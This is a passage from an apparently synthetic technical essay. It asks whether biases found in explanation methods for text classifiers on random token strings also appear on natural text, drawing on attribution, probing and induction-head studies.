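| Token in context | `#0` or `#1`, and the context token | `#0` and `#1` |
| Ordered pair | Both, through their order | None |

An explanation of the ordered pair that is perfect by one standard would be completely wrong by the other. Similarly, in natural language, "not" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but it changes the meaning of "good" and "bad" when it comes before them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion leaves out such interactions.

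Kamp and colleagues' uniform reference for random strings is also data-centred, because it follows from the random labels and not from the model.

The objection applies less to GECOBench than to data-centred tests in general. A classifier that distinguishes the versions with more than 99 per cent accuracy must use the changed words, because nothing else differs between the versions. But it may use other words too. "Kitchen" could push BERT's output towards "female" in every version without changing the answer. A faithful method would then give "kitchen" some of the importance, which would lower the method's mass accuracy. Wilming and colleagues regard such a loss as a useful sign of bias in the model, but the same loss would occur if the model did not use "kitchen" and the method highlighted it by mistake. Replacing the word and measuring the change in the output would help distinguish these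 cases, and would turn GECOBench's data-centred ground truth into a model-centred one.

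## Which findings carry over from artificial data to natural text

A bias on random strings matters to users of attribution methods only if they can infer something from it about real text. The weakest claim is that the bias has the same direction on both, so a method that overweights the end of random strings also overweights the end of real texts. A stronger claim is that the methods keep their ranking, so the most biased method on random strings is also the most biased on real texts. The strongest claim is that the bias has the same size, in which case users could measure it on random strings and correct their explanations of real texts for it.

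A match in the direction of a bias between artificial data and natural text is convincing only if it appears in several models, because two unrelated biases that can only lean early or late will agree half the time. Comparing how explanation methods rank requires the same methods, with the same settings, in both experiments. With six methods, the rankings must also agree closely, because two random rankings have a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in eight.

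The size of a position bias can be compared between artificial data and natural text only if both are measured with the same unit and the same number of positions. Suppose one of 20 positions, near the end, holds 31 per cent of the top-1 tokens and the others share the rest equally. Bias-agg, the distance from the no-bias reference, is then 0.30. If the positions are grouped into a beginning, a middle and an end of seven, six and seven tokens, the same top-1 tokens give a distance of only 0.15. A score of 0.30 for tokens and one of 0.15 for thirds of a text can therefore come from the same behavior.

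### Random strings and causal text compared

Kamp and colleagues ran the same six methods on both kinds of data. The table compares their main findings.

| Finding | Random strings | Causal text | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's top-1 tokens tend to fall late | Yes | Slightly, mostly in non-causal inputs | Yes |
| LIME is consistent across seeds | One of the two most consistent methods | The most consistent method | Yes |
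| The method that differs most from the others is also the most biased | Position: 6 of 6 cases | Both models on causal inputs, less clearly on non-causal ones | Mostly |
| ModernBERT has less position bias than BERT | In 13 of 18 comparisons | Clearly on non-causal inputs, unevenly on causal ones | In part |
| ModernBERT's position preferences are more consistent across seeds | In 12 of 18 comparisons | No general advantage | No |
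| Integrated Gradients is consistent across seeds | One of the two most consistent methods | No longer among the most consistent | No |
| The plain gradient has the most position bias | In 5 of 6 cases | On causal inputs, Integrated Gradients (BERT) and Partition SHAP (ModernBERT) have more | No |
| ModernBERT has more lexical bias than BERT | In 14 of 18 comparisons, with one tie | Not measured | Unknown |
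| Lexical and position bias trade off | Reported for two models | Not measured | Unknown |

Explanations for BERT favored later tokens on both random sequences and causal text, which supports a shared direction of bias, but only for that model. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favored the first token on random full stops and commas, and Kamp and colleagues report no direction on causal text. Even for BERT, the two results may have different causes. A preference for the last few tokens of any input would produce both, but a classifier that relies more on the last sentence would produce only the result on causal text.

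The other two successes are also weaker than they look. LIME and Integrated Gradients stood out as consistent on random strings, but one of them would rank first on causal text a third of the time by chance alone. The triangle inequality links a method's bias to its difference from the other methods in any dataset, so we would expect to see that link again even if nothing about the methods carried over.

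The ranking of the methods did not carry over, but natural text may not be the reason. The published scores can also be used to compare the rankings on the three artificial datasets with each other, which Kamp and colleagues did not do. The table gives the rank correlations for position bias.

| Datasets compared | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| noun-det-period and period-comma | 0.81 | 0.35 |
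| period-comma and unique-punctuation | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| noun-det-period and unique-punctuation | 0.46 | 0.28 |

For ModernBERT, replacing one set of random tokens with another changes the ranking of explanation methods a great deal. Some of this change may be noise, because ModernBERT's scores on unique-punctuation are all 0.10 or lower. Either way, a ranking this unstable is unlikely to hold on real sentences.

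### Too many changes at once

Between the two experiments, word frequencies went from equal to very unequal, and the classifiers went from chance level to F1 scores above 0.98. The unit changed from the token to the sentence, and the number of positions fell from 20 to three. Inputs grew from 20 tokens to an average of 64 words.

A finding can fail to carry over for more than one reason. For example, runs with different seeds agreed more closely on causal text than on random strings. A strong causal signal may have led all the runs to rely on the same words, but having only three positions probably also lowered the distances between runs.

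When a finding carries over, the reason is also unclear. A bias could stay the same because none of these changes affects it, or because two changes have opposite effects that cancel out.

### The plain gradient as worst and best

The plain gradient seems to be the least trustworthy method on random strings, but Bastings and colleagues found that its norm was the best way to find planted shortcuts in BERT. The results may differ because the two studies reduced the gradient to a single score in different ways. In the shortcut test, using the mean instead of the norm worked badly.

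The software that Kamp and colleagues used makes this unlikely. ferret adds up the numbers in each token's gradient, but positive and negative values don't cancel, because the Captum routine that supplies them returns absolute values by default and ferret keeps that default. The sum is therefore an L1 norm, and Bastings and colleagues got equally good results on BERT with L1 and L2 norms. This code comes from ferret's development version, and the release that Kamp and colleagues used could differ, but the all-positive scores in the library's published example fit an L1 norm.

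The same code also raises a doubt about the Integrated Gradients result. ferret offers the method with or without multiplication by the input and passes that choice to Captum, which multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference input. That step is already part of the original formula, so if Kamp and colleagues used this code, their multiplied version is the standard method. Their other version averages the gradients along the path and adds them up with their signs, and its scores need not add up to the change in the output. The consistency reported for "Integrated Gradients" on random strings would then belong to this unusual variant, and the standard method would be the least consistent of the six for ModernBERT.

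ferret also uses padding tokens as the reference input. In the shortcut test on BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that padding did worse than mask tokens in eight of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, when they explained the score before its conversion to a probability, as ferret does. A poor result for Integrated Gradients in ferret may therefore come partly from this setting.

### Bias without a signal and error with one

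Since both studies seem to have used a norm, the difference between their results for the plain gradient more likely comes from the data. A simple model shows how:

score of token i = effect of token i + bias of its position

Suppose no token in a random string has an effect above 0.001, and the method adds 0.002 to the score of the first token. The first token then ranks first in every string, and Bias-agg reaches its maximum of 0.92. If a token with an effect of 0.5 is inserted at a random place, the method ranks that token first every time, even though its bias is the same. The result is similar if the bias multiplies scores, because doubling the first token's score doesn't change which token ranks first when another has 500 times its effect.

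The shortcut test confirms that position had little influence when the signal was strong. For BERT, the gradient norm missed only about 1 per cent of the single tokens planted at random positions. Even if all these misses fell on one position, they could raise Bias-agg to only about 0.02 in texts of 20 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets. On random strings, by contrast, BERT's scores for the plain gradient were 0.39 to 0.53.

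A top-1 count on random strings therefore measures which token a method ranks first when several have nearly equal effects. This matters for real text when several words have similar effects, as in a review with many mild complaints, but much less when a single word decides the class. The three-sentence inputs lie between these cases, because each causal sentence contains a signal and a small bias could decide which sentence ranks first. Even on these inputs, the plain gradient was not the most biased method. If its preferences on random strings came from the models, training on a real task may have changed those preferences.

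An experimenter could plant a token in random strings and gradually increase how reliably it predicts the label, to measure how strong a signal must be to overcome each method's bias. The token would be useless at 50 per cent reliability, leaving the bias to determine the ranking, and would fully determine the label at 100 per cent. The reliability at which Bias-agg falls to near zero would be more useful to practitioners than a single score measured without any signal.

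### From noise to photographs

Image researchers can change the background of a picture while keeping the object that determines its class. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed shapes made of four blocks on white noise (each pixel independent), smoothed noise (neighbouring pixels related) and photographs. They trained up to three types of classifier on each of four tasks and tested 16 explanation methods, counting the shapes' pixels as the correct explanation.

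By this data-centred standard, explanations were usually worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, probably because related background pixels act as suppressors. The ranking of the methods varied so much that no method was best overall. On smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks.

The change from noise to photographs is harder to interpret because the strength of the signal changed as well. Clark and colleagues adjusted the weight of the shape until the classifiers were at least 80 per cent accurate. In the simplest task, this weight was 0.03 on white noise, 0.02 on smoothed noise and 0.10 on photographs. An explanation could therefore look better on photographs just because the shape stood out more. They note that the signal's strength could instead be fixed for all backgrounds, but then the classifiers would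 differ in accuracy. Researchers who compare random strings with real sentences also have to choose between fixing the signal's strength and keeping accuracy similar.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses both the block shapes and a more natural dataset of real brain scans with artificial lesions, which are less regular in shape than the blocks.

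### Sentences made of nonsense words

Results from natural text can also fail to carry over to artificial data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, studied probes, small models used to recover a sentence's grammar from a language model's internal vectors. They trained the probes on real English sentences and tested them on similar sentences in which nonsense words of the same grammatical form replaced many of the real ones. For instance, "Heavy rain caused floods" might become "Heavy blick caused stumms", which keeps the grammar but loses much of the meaning.

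One probe predicts which words have a direct grammatical link. On nonsense sentences, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three language models. It still did better than the simple comparison methods, by 20.4 points for BERT. The conclusion that the models' vectors help to predict grammar therefore held for this probe, though the size of the effect changed.

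The other probe predicts how many grammatical links separate each pair of words. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and the true distances. A simple baseline always predicts the most common structure for a sentence of a given length.

| Model | Lead over the simple method, real sentences | Lead, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | 0.074 | 0.017 |

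BERT and RoBERTa were almost tied on real sentences but not on nonsense. GPT-2 scored slightly lower than a method that links each word to its neighbour (0.580 against 0.584). A ranking of models by their knowledge of grammar would therefore depend on the test data.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell leave open whether the models encode less grammar than people thought, because the fault could lie in the probes. A probe trained only on real words may rely on their meaning even if the vectors also contain enough grammatical information. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense sentences too, but the researchers had too few nonsense words to do this.

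### Attention heads tested on random tokens

Research on attention heads offers the closest parallel, because it has used random tokens to identify parts of language models and then examined the same parts on natural text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In this sequence, an induction head at the second "lamp" attends to "seven", which helps the model predict that "seven" comes next:

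`fork lamp seven cloud fork lamp`

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tests for this behavior with repeated sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this test in which a sequence of 50 tokens, all equally likely apart from a reserved group, appears twice in a row. A head's score is the average attention it gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

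Natural text rarely triggers induction as strongly as artificial data does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far the output of each attention head in GPT-2 departs from what the head's average behavior predicts. On ordinary web text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the 144 heads. When GPT-2 received the same text twice in a row, four induction heads showed the largest increases in this measure, while a head that responds to position fell from 0.395 to 0.166. Both conditions used real text, so repetition alone was enough to change the ranking.

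*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that this simple copying pattern accounts for less than 2 per cent of attention on prose. Attention was more than twice as strong when the last two tokens matched an earlier passage as when only one did, and stronger still when three did. The behavior on random tokens is therefore real, but its size there is a poor measure of its importance in prose.

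A high score on random tokens also does not identify a head's role. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy the missing name, "Mary", into the prediction. Most of these also promote the next token on repeated random sequences, so the artificial test makes them appear to have a different role. The forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads do complicated work on natural text and copy only when random tokens leave no other useful pattern. An attribution method might similarly show a position preference mainly when no word stands out.

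Tests on random tokens can also miss heads. The same post mentions heads in GPT-2 that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token-copying heads, which copy the next token, from word-copying heads, which copy whole words. In Llama-2-7b, when the next word has several tokens, token-copying heads attend to its next token and word-copying heads attend to its end. Random single tokens don't form words, so they are suitable only for testing token-copying heads.

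Follow-up tests on natural text can be narrow. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off the induction heads reduced two models' performance on artificial sequences to chance, while a third, larger model stayed somewhat above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models rely on induction heads for the artificial task, but the natural-language test used only one of the models and one simple type of sentence.

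### A direct test of transfer

*iTAG* (2026) measures how well results on artificial text predict results on natural text, which none of these other experiments set out to do. It studies causal discovery, the task of working out from texts what causes what. It generates realistic text from a known diagram of causes and effects, runs several algorithms on this text and on matched real text, and compares their scores. For diagrams with three to ten variables, scores on the generated text strongly predicted scores on the real text. Texts made from fixed templates followed the diagrams perfectly but were easy to recognise as artificial.

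One objection is that scores on both kinds of text change with the number of variables, so they would correlate even if the generated text were a poor substitute for natural text. Comparing algorithms on diagrams of the same size avoids this problem. The paper limits its conclusion to the tested range and does not recommend replacing real-world evaluation with generated text.

Researchers could test attribution bias in the same way, without needing the correct explanations. They would measure each method's bias for many models on random strings and on matched real texts, then calculate how well one set of scores predicts the other. Kamp and colleagues' two models are too few for this.

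### A ladder of datasets

Finding out why a result fails to carry over would require changing the data one factor at a time. All five datasets in the following table could come from one collection of three-sentence texts, so that they share lengths and vocabulary.

| Dataset | How to make it | What it adds | What a change in bias would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | Replace every token with a random entry from the list of distinct tokens | Starting point | |
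| Random tokens at natural frequencies | Replace every token with a random draw from the running text | Unequal word frequencies | The method or model treats common and rare words differently |
| Scrambled text | Shuffle the tokens within each text | Words that occur together | Topics or related words affect the scores |
| Permuted sentences | Restore the sentences and use all six orders | Grammar and word order | Sentence structure affects the scores |
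| Unaltered text | Keep only the original order | Links between sentences | The natural order of information affects the scores |

The first two steps would be especially useful for investigating the cause of lexical bias. If a method favored full stops only once they became common, their frequency would be a likely cause. If it already favored them when all tokens were equally common, the cause could not be their frequency in the test data, but it could still be their frequency in pre-training.

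In the first three datasets, every position has the same mix of words on average, so a uniform distribution over token positions can serve as the reference for texts of equal length. From the fourth dataset on, words tend to occur in particular positions within a sentence, and only the comparison between sentences remains balanced. An experimenter should therefore count picks by thirds of the text in every dataset, and also by token where this is valid. In unaltered text, the first sentence may really be more informative than the others. Permuting the sentences of the same texts would show how much of a positional preference remains when every sentence appears in every position.

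Kamp and colleagues went straight from a small version of the first dataset to the fourth. Rahimi and colleagues compared scrambled text with natural text, but they studied next-word prediction and used a sliding window instead of permuted sentences. None of these studies tested the second dataset, which would isolate the effect of word frequency.

The strength of the signal has to vary independently of the dataset. One could run each of the five datasets twice, once with random labels and once with a planted token that determines the label. Only the last three could also use real labels, because the first two contain nothing from the original text. Models, seeds and software settings should stay the same throughout.

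Training two models with ten seeds each under ten such conditions requires 200 runs. At the running times that Kamp and colleagues report for their causal texts, training would take about 23 hours on one graphics card. Explaining 600 test texts per run with all six methods would take another 17 days.

Even this design assumes that the effect of each factor does not depend on the others. For example, if unequal frequencies mattered only in grammatical sentences, the second dataset would show no change, and their effect would be attributed to the factor added in the fourth. Researchers cannot average over every order of adding the factors, as SHAP does with tokens, but they could add nonsense sentences like those of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell. Making all the nonsense words equally common would test whether grammar affects the scores even without frequency differences among the replaced words.
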